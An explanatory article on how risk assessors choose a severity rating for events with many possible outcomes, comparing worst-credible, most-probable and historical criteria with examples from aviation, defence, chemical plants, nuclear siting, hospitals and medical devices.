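# Severity criteria for rare catastrophic risks: worst credible, most probable and historical record

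## What severity means when one event can end in many ways

Severity measures how bad an outcome is, and likelihood measures how often to expect something. Engineers, regulators and safety managers usually rate each danger on both and combine the two ratings into a level of risk. Most dangers can end in several ways, so somebody has to decide which ending the severity rating describes.

Under most guidance, assessors rate the severity of an event that can end in many ways by the worst outcome they find credible, the most probable outcome, or what happened in past cases. The choice matters most for rare catastrophic risks, where the usual outcome is mild and the worst is enormous. A catastrophic failure of an advanced AI system would be one such risk, and there is little or no historical record of such failures to consult.

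### One landing, three severities

*Operational Risk Assessment* (Nisula, 2009) illustrates the problem with a fictitious landing. Jari Nisula, who managed airline safety systems at Airbus, was presenting the work of ARMS (Airline Risk Management Solutions), a group of safety practitioners who wanted a better way to rate incidents. In his example, a maintenance error has reduced the braking capability of a single-aisle aircraft with 110 passengers. The aircraft almost runs off the end of the runway but stops in time, with a few blown tyres.

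A safety officer now has to enter a severity for this landing. Nisula listed three candidates: the actual outcome, which was blown tyres; the most likely accident, an overrun with some injuries and few deaths, if any; and the worst case, an overrun that killed everyone aboard. Even the worst case can vary, since the same fault could occur on a bigger aircraft or at a more critical airport. Nisula asked whether the officer should count those possibilities too.

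The likelihood rating is just as ambiguous. It could refer to the same maintenance error, to near-overruns or to actual overruns, on this type of aircraft or on any type.

Only the blown tyres are a fact. Nisula pointed out that they aren't very interesting, because the landing is over and nobody can change it. The officer cares about a similar landing in the future, and anything she writes about that one is a projection. At the time, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) defined risk with reference to the "worst foreseeable situation", which Nisula thought tended to imply that everybody dies. He thought the most probable accident might be more useful in practice. ARMS replaced ICAO's phrase with "potential outcomes" in its own definition, which no longer favours the worst case but doesn't specify which potential outcome to rate.

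A year later Nisula (2010) used a second example, a passenger who smokes in the lavatory. The mildest outcome is a cigarette butt and a report, with no fire. In worse ones, smoke and flames injure a few passengers, or toxic fumes injure many and kill some. In the worst, the aircraft burns until nobody can control it. Nisula was stricter here, requiring that the rating refer to an accident, however improbable, and never to an intermediate state. This rules out rating the lavatory case by the cigarette butt (and, by the same reasoning, the landing by the tyres), but it leaves several very different accidents to choose from. According to ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies* (2026), the ARMS group no longer meets and nobody has reviewed its procedure for classifying events since 2010.

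### Hazard, event and outcome

Part of the confusion comes from using one word for several stages of the same sequence of events. The FAA (2024), the American aviation regulator, separates these stages in version 1.0 of its *Safety Risk Management Guidance*.

A *hazard* is a condition or object that can cause or contribute to harm. The reduced braking capability is a hazard, and the maintenance error is its cause. An *event* is the moment when something goes wrong because of the hazard. The FAA describes it as the system deviating from its expected operation or intended function. Here, the aircraft fails to slow down as it should, and nobody yet knows how much harm will follow. An *outcome*, which the FAA also calls an "effect", is one of the ways the event can end, including how much harm it does. The blown tyres, the overrun with injuries and the total loss are three outcomes of one event.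 An event that could have caused serious harm but didn't is a *near miss*.

Safety measures can prevent the event or reduce the harm it causes. Better maintenance checks would stop the hazard from becoming an event, while a longer stretch of clear ground beyond the runway would make the outcome milder. The outcome also depends on circumstances. In the FAA's example, an event may lead to harm during landing but not in cruise.

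*Severity*, then, describes an outcome. The FAA treats it as a prediction of how bad an outcome can be, and its teams assign a severity to each outcome of a hazard without considering how likely that outcome is. The agency's scale has five categories, which come from Order 8040.4, its order on safety risk management. Any one of the effects listed for a category is enough to put an outcome in it.

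| Category | Effects |
|---|---|
| 5, Minimal | Negligible safety effect |
| 4, Minor | 1–2 minor injuries; minor damage to a manned aircraft; substantial damage to an unmanned aircraft of at least 55 pounds |
| 3, Major | 1–2 serious injuries; 3 or more minor injuries; substantial damage to a manned aircraft; hull loss of an unmanned aircraft of at least 55 pounds |
| 2, Hazardous | 1–2 deaths without hull loss of a manned aircraft; hull loss of a manned aircraft without deaths; 3 or more serious injuries |
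| 1, Catastrophic | 3 or more deaths; hull loss of a manned aircraft with at least 1 death |

On this scale, a few blown tyres would probably count as Minor. An overrun without deaths could be Major or Hazardous, depending on the injuries and the damage to the aircraft. One death would make it Hazardous, or Catastrophic if the aircraft is also destroyed. The loss of everyone aboard would be Catastrophic. The possible outcomes of a single event therefore span four of the five categories, and the scale doesn't help the officer choose among them because it classifies one outcome at a time.

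The categories are also ranked, but the intervals between them are not fixed. The catastrophic category has no upper limit, so an accident that kills three people receives the same rating as one that kills every passenger on the aircraft.

Some definitions of severity include one of the criteria. IEEE's *Hazard Severity*, a short reference entry, defines severity as a classification of the "worst-credible consequence" that a hazard scenario can produce without any protective intervention. An assessor applying this definition to the landing only has to decide which consequences are credible. The definition also disregards existing safeguards, whereas the FAA has its teams document existing controls first because these affect both severity and likelihood. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about the severity of the same hazard simply because they use different definitions.

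*Likelihood* also needs care, because it can refer to an event or to an outcome. The FAA uses it for the outcome, meaning the chance that the hazard occurs and has an effect of a specific severity. A team calculates it by dividing the expected number of such effects by the number of flight hours exposed to the hazard. The scale runs from Frequent, at least once in 100,000 flight hours, to Extremely Improbable, less than once in 10 billion. In the landing example, a fatal overrun must be less likely than a braking shortfall if most shortfalls end harmlessly.

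### The risk matrix

A *risk matrix* is a table that turns a severity category and a likelihood category into a risk level. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, the designer typically divides each axis into three to eight bands and gives each cell a label such as a risk class, a score or a priority. One of its examples, from Issue 2 of the British defence safety standard Def Stan 00-56, crosses four severity categories, from Negligible to Catastrophic, with six likelihood categories, from Incredible to Frequent. Each of the 24 cells holds a risk class from A, the most significant, to D, the least. A Frequent accident is class A unless its severity is Negligible, which lowers it to B. An Incredible accident is class D unless its severity is Catastrophic, which raises it to C.

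The class determines which level of management has to approve the risk. An accident in the Remote row falls in class B if the assessors call it Catastrophic and in class D if they call it Negligible. Careful assessors would also adjust the likelihood to match the outcome they chose, so the class may not change that much, but the choice of severity can still change who has to approve the risk.

The risk matrix is deliberately coarse. When its axes have numerical scales, adjacent bands typically differ by a factor of ten, so the risk within a single cell can vary by a factor of 100. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends the matrix for a first sift of safety issues, so that attention goes to the largest ones and senior managers aren't overwhelmed by minor ones, but warns against relying on it alone for complex or high-consequence issues.

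Each point on a risk matrix combines one severity with one likelihood. ICAO describes the two scales as rating the likelihood and severity "of a particular outcome", so someone has to choose which outcome to rate. The UK Ministry of Defence lists this among the method's disadvantages. It gives the example of a fire, which can end in anything from no harm to multiple deaths, making it difficult to choose a single pair of ratings. A wide range of possible outcomes also leaves room for bias because, as the Ministry notes, experts who know the layout of the matrix may lean, consciously or not, towards estimates that attract less scrutiny from management.

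The FAA has its teams plot every outcome of a hazard as a separate point on the risk matrix, rather than choosing one. The hazard is high risk if any point is in the red region, medium if none is red but at least one is yellow, and low otherwise. This method includes both the catastrophic and the trivial outcomes, but it requires a likelihood estimate for each.

Other guidance leaves the choice to the user. Standards Malaysia's *MS IEC/ISO 31010:2011* (2011) reproduces the 2009 edition of an international standard on risk assessment techniques. It notes that minor problems are usually more common than catastrophes, so the user can rank the most common outcome, the most serious one or some other combination. According to the standard, it is appropriate in many cases to focus on the most serious credible outcomes, and in some cases to enter common problems and unlikely catastrophes as separate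 risks. IEC's *Risk management* (2019) has since replaced the 2009 edition.

The same 2009 text includes the *FN curve*, a method that doesn't need a single severity. The curve shows how frequently N or more people are harmed, for every value of N, so it represents the range of possible outcomes as a line instead of the single point used in a matrix. It takes far more data and skilled analysts to prepare, and non-specialists often find it hard to interpret, which partly explains why people keep using matrices.

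### Three ways to get one value

The possible outcomes of an event form a probability distribution, in which each outcome has a probability and the probabilities add up to one. A single severity rating summarizes that distribution, and each of the three criteria summarizes it differently. Here, $x$ is the harm in an outcome and $p(x)$ is the probability of that outcome once the event has happened.

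- The *worst credible criterion* takes the highest value above a cut-off, $\max\{x : p(x) \geq c\}$. The cut-off $c$ is the *credibility floor*, the probability below which assessors leave an outcome out. Some floors are explicit (the FAA lets its teams ignore any effect with a probability below 1 in 100 billion), while others stay hidden in the word "credible".
- The *most probable criterion* takes the mode, the value of $x$ at which $p(x)$ is largest.
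- The *historical-record criterion* takes some summary of the harm in past events of the same kind, $s(x_1, \dots, x_n)$. The function $s$ could pick out the largest past harm, the commonest or the average, and somebody has to choose it. Somebody also has to choose the *reference class*, the set of past cases that count as comparable.

Applying either of the first two formulas requires knowing the distribution, or at least judging its shape. The historical formula needs only a list of past cases, which is a sample from the distribution and may be very small.

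For the landing, the worst credible criterion gives the death of everyone aboard, if the assessors find a total loss credible. The historical-record criterion gives the blown tyres if this landing is the only case on file, and something worse if the file includes overruns at other airlines. The most probable criterion gives Nisula's middle candidate, the most likely *accident*, only if harmless outcomes are excluded. If they are included, and most near-overruns end with the aircraft safely on the runway, it gives an outcome with little or no harm.

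### A numerical example

The landing has no numbers attached, so a simple invented case will serve for comparing the criteria. Suppose that some event happens on average once in ten years and can end in four ways:

| Deaths | Probability, given the event | How often this outcome occurs, on average | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | once in about 11 years | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09 | once in about 110 years | 0.009 |
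| 100 | 0.009 | once in about 1,100 years | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | once in 10,000 years | 1 |
| **All outcomes** | **1** | **once in 10 years** | **about 1.1** |

The last column multiplies the deaths in each outcome by its yearly rate. For the bottom outcome, this is 10,000 deaths times 0.1 events a year times 0.001, or one death a year. The total of about 1.1 deaths a year is a long-run average and a poor guide to any particular year, since in most years the event doesn't happen, and when it does, nine times out of ten nobody dies.

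This distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that rare extreme outcomes account for much or most of the total harm. The number of deaths rises a hundredfold from each outcome to the next (1, 100 and 10,000), while the probability falls only about tenfold, so the rarest outcome accounts for about 91% of the expected deaths.

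## Rating by the worst credible outcome

Under the worst credible criterion, the 10,000-death outcome in the invented example alone determines the severity rating if the assessors find it credible, and otherwise has no effect on it.

Assessors list the ways the event could end, strike out the ones they don't find credible, and rate the event by the most severe outcome left. For Nisula's landing, a team might list his three candidates and add an overrun into a fuel depot that also kills people on the ground. Many teams would strike out the fuel depot and rate the landing by the death of everyone aboard. A team that considered how slowly the aircraft was moving at the end of the runway might strike out that outcome too, and rate the landing by a few injuries. Both teams would have followed the procedure, and would disagree only about which outcomes are credible.

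### How unlikely is incredible?

The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026), which applies to air traffic control, defines an effect as credible if it is "reasonable to expect" under the operating conditions in question and within the lifetime of a typical air traffic control system, which the agency puts at 30 years. Panels take into account only controls that are already in operation and have a record of working. The agency warns that "possible is not necessarily the same as credible", but it doesn't attach a probability to either word.

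Read literally, an effect that people can expect within 30 years happens at least once in 30 years on average, so the credibility floor would be 1 in 30 a year. A yearly floor can be compared with the *exceedance rate*, which is how often per year harm reaches or passes a given level. In the invented example, the event happens once in ten years and kills at least one person in a tenth of cases, so the exceedance rate for one death is 1 in 100 a year. The table tests each level of harm against three floors.

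| Harm | Exceedance rate, per year | Floor of 1 in 30 | Floor of 1 in 2,000 | Floor of 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death or more | 1 in 100 | not credible | credible | credible |
| 100 deaths or more | 1 in 1,000 | not credible | credible | credible |
| 10,000 deaths or more | 1 in 10,000 | not credible | not credible | credible |
| **Resulting severity** | | **no deaths** | **100 deaths** | **10,000 deaths** |

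The event and its probabilities are the same in all three columns, so the floor alone moves the severity from no deaths to 10,000.

The result in the first column is odd because few panels would call an event harmless if it had about a 26% chance of killing somebody at least once in 30 years. The FAA's phrase "reasonable to expect" doesn't require them to, since it could also mean a modest chance. If a panel requires a 10% chance over 30 years, the minimum annual probability is about 1 in 285 and the worst credible outcome is one death. Lowering the requirement to 1% reduces that minimum to about 1 in 3,000 and raises the outcome to 100 deaths.

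The floor should apply to the exceedance rate because assessors could otherwise remove a disaster from the rating by describing it in more detail. Suppose they split the worst outcome into ten equally likely versions, with 9,100 deaths, 9,200 deaths and so on up to 10,000. Each version happens once in 100,000 years. If a floor of 1 in 20,000 applies to each version's own rate, all ten drop out and the severity falls to 100 deaths. The exceedance rate for a given death toll adds the rates of all outcomes at least that severe, so the same floor gives 9,600 deaths.

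The floor of 1 in 100 billion in the FAA's 2024 guidance also appears, without a unit, in the agency's *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023), Order 8040.4C. The FAA bases its likelihood scale on flight hours, so the natural reading is a probability per flight hour. For a fleet that flies 20 million hours a year (a round number for illustration), that is once in 5,000 years. If the unit were a year, the floor would be once in 100 billion years, several times the age of the universe.

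Even if the order's floor is read as a rate per flight hour, it is about 170 times lower than once in 30 years. The two thresholds can coexist because the FAA lets an office use its own method when a safety issue affects no other office. So an outcome that air traffic control would discard could stay in the assessment once a second office is involved.

The FAA also tells air traffic panels that severity is independent of likelihood and that they must determine severity first. Panels can't fully separate the two, because when they rule out an effect as not credible before rating severity, they are already judging its likelihood, often without putting a number on it.

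### Four wordings of a military standard

The US Department of Defense has changed its position on rating by the worst credible outcome more than once. Its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, sets out how military programmes and their contractors should rate the hazards of weapons, vehicles and facilities. In the standard, "mishap" means an accident.

| Edition | Year | What severity measures |
|---|---|---|
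| A | 1977 | "worst potential consequences" |
| C | 1993 | "worst credible mishap" |
| D | 2000 | "most reasonable credible mishap" |
| E | 2012 | "magnitude of potential consequences of a mishap" |

The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), edition A, did not require outcomes to be credible. It kept unlikely outcomes in the assessment and showed their unlikelihood on a probability scale that ran down to "Impossible". Edition C (1993) uses the word "credible" but does not define it, although it defines 25 other terms, including "condition" and "contractor". A contractor who wanted to leave out an unwelcome outcome had to persuade the programme's managers that it wasn't credible, without a definition to appeal to.

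The phrase "most reasonable credible mishap" in the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), edition D, is harder to interpret. It might mean the worst mishap that a reasonable person would consider, or the mishap that is most reasonable to expect, which is close to the most probable criterion. The landing would probably be rated on the death of everyone aboard under the first reading, and on an overrun with a few injuries under the second. Edition D doesn't define "credible" either.

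The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* dropped both "worst" and "credible" in 2012. Assessors choose a category by identifying the "potential for death or injury, environmental impact, or monetary loss". A hazard is Catastrophic if it "could result in" a death or certain other outcomes. The department doesn't explain how remote a possibility "could" covers. Read literally, the wording is close to the 1977 position, in which any conceivable death counts, though assessors trained on edition C may still look for the worst credible mishap out of habit.

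The current standard is still based on edition E. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) dates Change 1 of that edition to 27 September 2023. In their slide presentation *MIL-STD-882E*, Pentagon officials DeLuca and Vega (2024) linked the change to the department's work on reducing harm to civilians. They also reported that a technical working group had found 62 gaps in edition E, and that edition F would follow if the department decided to keep and revise the standard.

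### Worst cases that ignore the safeguards

Air traffic panels take existing controls into account before they decide what is credible. By contrast, process safety engineers, who deal with fires, explosions and toxic releases at chemical plants, commonly rate severity as if every safeguard had failed. They assume, for example, that the alarm stays silent, the operator does nothing and the relief valve sticks. They account for the safeguards later, when they estimate likelihood.

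Rating severity without counting safeguards keeps the reason for each safeguard on record. Suppose that a tank would burst without its relief valve. If a team assumes the valve works, it may rate overpressure as a minor hazard, and a manager looking for savings then sees an expensive valve protecting against something minor. The drawback of leaving out the valve is that the severity rating doesn't describe the plant as built, and it stays the same however many valves the owner adds.

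The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) goes further and leaves little to judgement. Under its Risk Management Program rule, the owner of a plant with large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals must model a worst-case release. The owner assumes that one vessel or pipe loses its entire contents, and chooses the one whose failure would cause harm at the greatest distance. If the substance is a toxic gas, all of it is assumed to escape within ten minutes. The default weather is a light wind of 1.5 metres per second in very stable air, which keeps the cloud concentrated. The owner can take account of a passive barrier, such as a wall around the tank, if it would survive the accident, but not of any safeguard that needs power or a person to operate it.

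The rule's scenario is a fixed set of assumptions that an inspector can check and that makes one plant roughly comparable with another. Nobody has to find the scenario credible. It also isn't the worst possible outcome, because the rule considers one vessel or pipe at a time, and a fire might burst several tanks at once.

The EPA also requires *alternative release scenarios*, which must be more likely than the worst case and, where possible, cause harm beyond the plant's boundary. In these scenarios, the owner may account for active safeguards, such as sprinklers and automatic shut-off valves, and assume more typical weather. Emergency planners thus receive both an extreme case and a more realistic one.

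In the 2025 edition of the UK government's National Risk Register, officials describe each risk by a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible form of the risk after they have discounted highly unlikely variations. They then estimate the likelihood of that scenario, over two years for malicious acts and five years for other risks. Severity and likelihood therefore refer to the same outcome, which the US definitions don't always ensure. But officials still have to judge which variations are too unlikely to include, and "reasonable" is no easier to define than "credible".

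### Crowding in the top category

If raters interpret "credible" broadly, they give too many hazards the top rating. Almost any failure in an aircraft, a weapon or a chemical plant can kill somebody if enough else goes wrong, and one death is often enough for the top category. The FAA defines Catastrophic in its air traffic manual as an accident with at least one fatality. This is stricter than the agency-wide scale, on which an accident with a single death can still be rated Hazardous.

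Top categories are also broad in national planning. The 2023 edition of the UK register put scenarios with more than 1,000 deaths in the highest fatality band. Its pandemic scenario had up to 840,000 deaths, but an accident with 1,001 would have received the same fatality score.

When most hazards are rated Catastrophic, their order of priority depends almost entirely on likelihood, the quantity that assessors know least about when the outcome is rare. The risk matrix may not help much with rare outcomes. The Department of Defense generally treats any probability below one in a million as Improbable, with no lower limit, and its matrix assigns the same Medium risk to an Improbable Catastrophic mishap and an Improbable mishap that makes someone miss a day of work.

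Assessors can respond by reading "credible" more strictly, which also gives them an easy way to avoid scrutiny from senior managers. In the Department of Defense's example matrix for edition D, a Remote mishap drops from Serious to Medium risk if the team decides that death isn't credible and lowers the severity from Catastrophic to Critical. The programme manager can then accept the risk without going to a more senior executive.

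### What assessors leave out

Assessors leave some severe outcomes off the list because they don't think of them. In the 2017 edition of the UK register, officials treated pandemic influenza and new infectious diseases as separate risks. They considered hundreds of thousands of deaths for influenza but only up to 100 for a new infectious disease, which was reasonable for a disease like SARS, which had spread less easily. Covid-19 was a new disease that spread as widely as influenza. Officials had considered a pandemic on that scale, but only for influenza.

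Other outcomes make the list but then seem impossible because the assessors multiply small probabilities. The FAA has its panels consider how many controls would have to fail before a catastrophe, and whether such extreme conditions could credibly coincide within the system's lifetime. The answer to the second question depends on whether the controls fail independently.

Suppose three controls each fail once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million demands. But if one in 100 of the first control's failures has a cause that also disables the other two, such as a power cut or a wrong entry in a shared database, all three fail together about once in 10,000 demands, or 100 times as often. A panel that overlooks the shared cause could believe it had been careful and still discard this outcome as not credible.

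Giving an outcome a low likelihood, rather than striking it out, keeps it in the file, where a reviewer can question the estimate. The FAA requires air traffic panels to document all the credible effects they identify, but the requirement does not cover effects that a panel considers possible but not credible. If nobody records such an effect, the manager who accepts the risk may never learn that the panel considered it.

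### The maximum credible accident

The nuclear industry has the longest experience of rating risks by their worst credible outcome. From the 1950s, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) judged proposed reactors by the *maximum credible accident*. The applicant identified the worst accident reviewers would consider credible, designed the plant to contain it, and calculated the radiation doses people nearby would receive. For water-cooled reactors, this accident was usually a complete break in the largest coolant pipe.

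In its 1962 siting rule, the AEC called for assuming a release at least as hazardous as that from any credible accident, and noted that such accidents generally involved substantial melting of the core. But the calculation assumed that the containment building would hold, with only slight leakage. That assumption was easier to defend while reactors were small. By the mid-1960s manufacturers were selling much larger ones, and the AEC's advisers realised that a molten core might break through the containment. The AEC relied on emergency cooling to stop the core from melting, and still did not require plants to withstand an accident in which that cooling also failed.

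F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety specialist, objected to this approach in a 1967 paper on reactor siting, arguing that no logical line separates credible accidents from incredible ones. He proposed instead judging the full range of accidents by how often they would happen and how much radioactivity they would release.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, began with a minor fault and became serious when a relief valve stuck open. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted. The containment held and little radioactivity escaped, so the maximum credible accident overestimated the harm to the public, as its designers had intended. It was less useful for preparation, and the commission that investigated for President Carter criticised the industry for concentrating on large pipe breaks. That focus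 had drawn attention away from smaller, slower accidents that depended on what the operators did.

In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far above the 5.7 metres the company was planning for. Managers doubted the assumptions behind the figure and commissioned more research instead of building defences. In March 2011, a tsunami of roughly 14 metres flooded the plant's backup power supply. Three reactor cores melted, and the containment did not hold.

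### Does the criterion protect against optimism?

People defend the worst credible criterion mainly as a protection against optimism. Those who build or run a system usually expect it to work, and a rare disaster is easy to explain away. Having to rate the worst case at least makes them discuss it. They also need less knowledge to apply the criterion, since they only have to judge whether an outcome is likely enough to count as credible, without estimating its exact probability.

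This protects against an optimistic estimate only if the estimate stays above the floor. In the invented example, suppose that the floor is 1 in 20,000 a year and the true probability of the outcome with 10,000 deaths is 1 in 10,000. If a team believes the outcome is one and a half times rarer than it is, its estimate is 1 in 15,000 and the severity doesn't change, which hides the error. If the team is wrong by a factor of three, its estimate is 1 in 30,000, so the outcome drops out and the severity falls a hundredfold, from 10,000 deaths to 100. The same error would reduce the expected deaths from about 1.1 a year to about 0.4.

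A lower probability floor leaves more room for optimistic estimates. With a floor of 1 in a million a year, the team would exclude the worst outcome only if it underestimated that outcome's probability by a factor of more than 100. But a floor that low also admits many other disasters, so more risks end up in the top category. Lowering the floor also doesn't help with an outcome that nobody listed.

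It also matters who decides what is credible. A plant owner can't tell the EPA that the largest tank will never fail, because the rule requires the owner to assume that it will. When a rating is based on the worst "credible" outcome, someone has to judge which outcomes are credible, and this is often done by the people who would have to pay for the measures a high rating requires.

The case for rating by the worst credible outcome is strongest early in a design, when changes are cheap. The Department of Defense advised in editions A, C and D of its standard that severity alone would generally be enough to rank hazards at that stage, because the first aim was to design them out. Edition D gives the example of keeping hazardous or toxic material out of the design. If the worst case later proves far-fetched, the designers have lost little more than their first choice of material. For hazards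 that remained after early design, the department had teams consider probability as well.

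## Rating by the most probable outcome

Under the most probable criterion, assessors rate the severity of the outcome the event would usually have, however bad the alternatives are.

People use "most likely" in at least three senses here, and the choice can change the rating.

| What the assessor looks for | Nisula's landing | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| The most likely outcome of the event | the aircraft stops on the runway | no deaths |
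| The most likely outcome, given that an accident follows | a slow overrun with some injuries | 1 death |
| The most plausible outcome | depends on the assessor | depends on the assessor |

The first two rows differ only in whether harmless endings count. In the invented example, one event in ten kills somebody. The probability of each deadly outcome, given an accident, is its original probability divided by that one in ten:

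$$p(x \mid \text{accident}) = \frac{p(x)}{P(\text{accident})}$$

This gives probabilities of 0.9 for one death, 0.09 for 100 deaths and 0.01 for 10,000. The division doesn't change their order of likelihood, so an assessor can find the most likely accident by ignoring the harmless outcomes and choosing the most probable of the rest.

Assessors cannot calculate the most plausible outcome with a formula, because plausibility is a judgement about how believable an account is. A detailed account of an accident can be easier to believe than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less probable. Two assessors who agree on every probability can still disagree about which outcome is most plausible.

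### Event Risk Classification

The ARMS group built its method for rating incidents, *Event Risk Classification* (ERC), on the most likely accident. A safety officer answers two questions about an event that has already happened:

1. If the event had escalated into an accident, what would have been the most probable outcome?
2. How effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that accident?

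For the first question, the officer keeps the aircraft, crew, airport and weather as they were and imagines the event getting worse. With rare exceptions, she shouldn't allow for a bigger aircraft or a more critical airport. If she can imagine credible accidents, even improbable ones, she picks the most probable and judges its typical consequence.

For the second question, she ignores the barriers that had already failed. She counts only the one that stopped the event and any others still in place behind it. Her two answers lead to a number in this matrix:

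| Most probable accident | Barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft lost, or 3 or more deaths | 50 | 102 | 502 | 2,500 |
| 1–2 deaths, multiple serious injuries or major damage | 10 | 21 | 101 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nisula scored the landing with the blown tyres at 500. The slow overrun belongs in the second row, and the last column applies because only luck kept the aircraft on the runway. Rating the landing by the loss of everyone aboard would have given 2,500. Scores in that column differ by a factor of five from one row to the next because losses from the three kinds of accident have a ratio of roughly 1:5:25 in insurance data.

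A passenger smoking in the lavatory scores only 50, even if the officer imagines an uncontrollable fire. Several good barriers stand between a cigarette and a fatal fire, so the event belongs in the left-hand column. The landing scores ten times as much, although the accident imagined for it is milder, because that accident came much closer to happening.

The officer scoring an event doesn't estimate how often it will recur, because the airline can account for frequency by adding up the scores of similar events. Ten cases of smoking at 50 points each total 500, the same as one landing scored at 500. If each score already included frequency, the total would count it twice.

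The first question has since shifted towards plausibility, from "most probable" in Nisula's 2009 version to "most credible" in ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024). The ICAO document describes this as subtly different from asking for the worst outcome. The worst credible criterion uses "credible" as a cut-off, whereas "most credible" ranks the outcomes above that cut-off, and an officer could reasonably rank them by something other than probability.

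ICAO also warns that ERC isn't valid for proactive assessments. ERC starts from an event, so it can't rate a new system that hasn't yet had an incident. ARMS designed a separate method for those assessments.

European regulators combine the most likely accident with something closer to a worst case. Under Regulation (EU) 2020/2034, in EASA's *Cover Regulation*, authorities rate an occurrence by the "worst likely accident outcome" and by how close it came to that outcome. Under the annex, in EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme*, the assessor determines severity in two steps, first identifying the most likely type of accident, then choosing a category of potential loss of life based on the aircraft's size and proximity to populated areas. For the landing, the most likely accident would presumably be a runway overrun. The second step could then rate the landing as more severe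 than ARMS did, because it is based on how many people the accident could kill, and 110 passengers were aboard.

### Hospitals and medical devices

Many British health services use a five-by-five matrix from the National Patient Safety Agency (NPSA), which closed in 2012. HSC Business Services Organisation's *Model matrix* (2026) is a recent copy from Northern Ireland. Staff choose a type of harm, such as injury to patients, and work along its row to find a consequence score from 1 to 5.

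NHS trusts word their scoring instructions differently. In *Appendix 6 risk grading matrix* (2022), ELFT, an East London trust, has staff score the "potential outcome" and then the likelihood of that adverse outcome. *Appendix 10 Risk Matrix* (2023), from RDaSH, a trust in northern England, also ties likelihood to the consequence. Gloucestershire Hospitals instead has staff score the likelihood of the risk occurring and its impact if it did. None of this wording specifies the most probable outcome, although a ward manager could easily read it that way.

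Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) came closer to rating by the most probable outcome. Under its *Risk Assessment Tool and Guidance* (2011), staff graded the "anticipated outcome", which most people would take to mean the one they expect. They graded each relevant type of harm separately, however, and kept the highest grade. A medication error that would probably cause a moderate injury and a minor breach of standards was therefore rated Moderate. HSE has since replaced this guidance. Its *Enterprise Risk Management Policy and Procedures 2023 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) defines impact as the consequence of the risk "should it occur", which fits any of the three criteria.

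South Cambridgeshire District Council's *Example of a Risk Assessment form* explicitly uses this criterion and heads its severity scale "Most Likely Severity". However, the top level is described as "Multiple deaths could be caused", and level 3 is for a hazard "capable of causing major injury". A volunteer who followed these descriptions might rate a hazard as much more severe than one who followed the heading.

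Medical device manufacturers follow the international standard ISO 14971, whose current edition dates from 2019. They commonly split the probability of harm into $P_1$, the chance that a hazardous situation arises, and $P_2$, the chance that the situation then leads to harm. A hazardous situation corresponds roughly to an event, and each harm it can cause has its own $P_2$.

Suppose an infusion pump runs too fast once in 100,000 infusions. In 90% of these cases the patient becomes drowsy, in 9% the patient needs emergency treatment, and in 1% the patient dies. If hospitals perform five million infusions a year with this pump, the fault will make about 45 patients drowsy each year and kill about one every two years. A manufacturer that records only the most probable harm would record the drowsiness and omit the emergencies and deaths.

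The standard doesn't call for that shortcut. When manufacturers can't estimate the probability of harm, they still have to list the possible consequences and use the list to evaluate the risk.

### Why rate the common outcome?

People who prefer the most probable criterion usually want ratings that colleagues will believe. An Australian consultant makes this case in Paladin Risk's *Risk Management – Estimating Consequence*, using the example of slips and falls at work. Somebody who slips could hit their head on a table and die, so a team that rates by the worst case gives slips the top severity. Slips are also almost certain to happen within a year, so the risk is rated extreme, even though the employer can do little about it in practice.

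He suggests that about 90 of 100 injuries from slips would be insignificant or minor (an illustration, not data), so slips should be rated somewhere in the minor range. Otherwise an organisation treats far more risks than it needs to, and its staff stop taking the ratings seriously. The complaint about too many top ratings is fair, but slips get an extreme rating because the team has combined the severity of a death with the likelihood of a slip.

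The 2011 Irish matrix shows how much this matters. Suppose slips on a reception floor happen once a month, broken bones once every three years and deaths less than once a century.

| Outcome rated | Impact | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruise | 1 | 5 (bruise) | 5, green |
| Fracture | 3 | 2 (fracture) | 6, amber |
| Death | 5 | 1 (death) | 5, green |
| Death | 5 | 5 (slip) | 25, red |

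If the team uses the likelihood of the death, the worst case no longer rates as an emergency. Rating by the most probable outcome also prevents the false alarm, and it is easier to apply. A typical outcome is nearly as likely as the event itself, so a team that confuses the two likelihoods makes a smaller error.

The fracture gets the highest score, although it is neither the most common outcome nor the worst. New Zealand's rail regulator, NZTA, generally recommends choosing the outcome with the highest score. In its *Risk matrix*, a derailment scores 9 for moderate property damage (likelihood "possible") and 5 for a death ("rare"), so it is rated 9. NZTA notes that less severe consequences are generally more common, and allows users to focus on the greatest consequence instead.

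### A rating of no deaths

In the invented example, the most probable outcome is no deaths, although the expected loss is about 1.1 deaths a year. An assessor who applied the criterion correctly and knew the probabilities exactly would therefore put the event in the lowest severity category.

Making the disaster worse doesn't change this. If the worst outcome killed ten million people instead of 10,000, the expected loss would rise to about 1,000 deaths a year, but the most probable outcome would still be no deaths. The criterion is almost as insensitive to the probability of the disaster. If the chance of 10,000 deaths rose from 0.001 to 0.08 and the chance of no deaths fell to 0.821, the expected loss would be about 80 deaths a year, but the severity rating would stay the same.

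Excluding harmless outcomes helps only a little. The most likely accident then kills one person, while the average accident kills about 110. Even if the probability of 10,000 deaths rose to 0.08, the most likely accident would still kill one person, because the probability of one death is 0.09.

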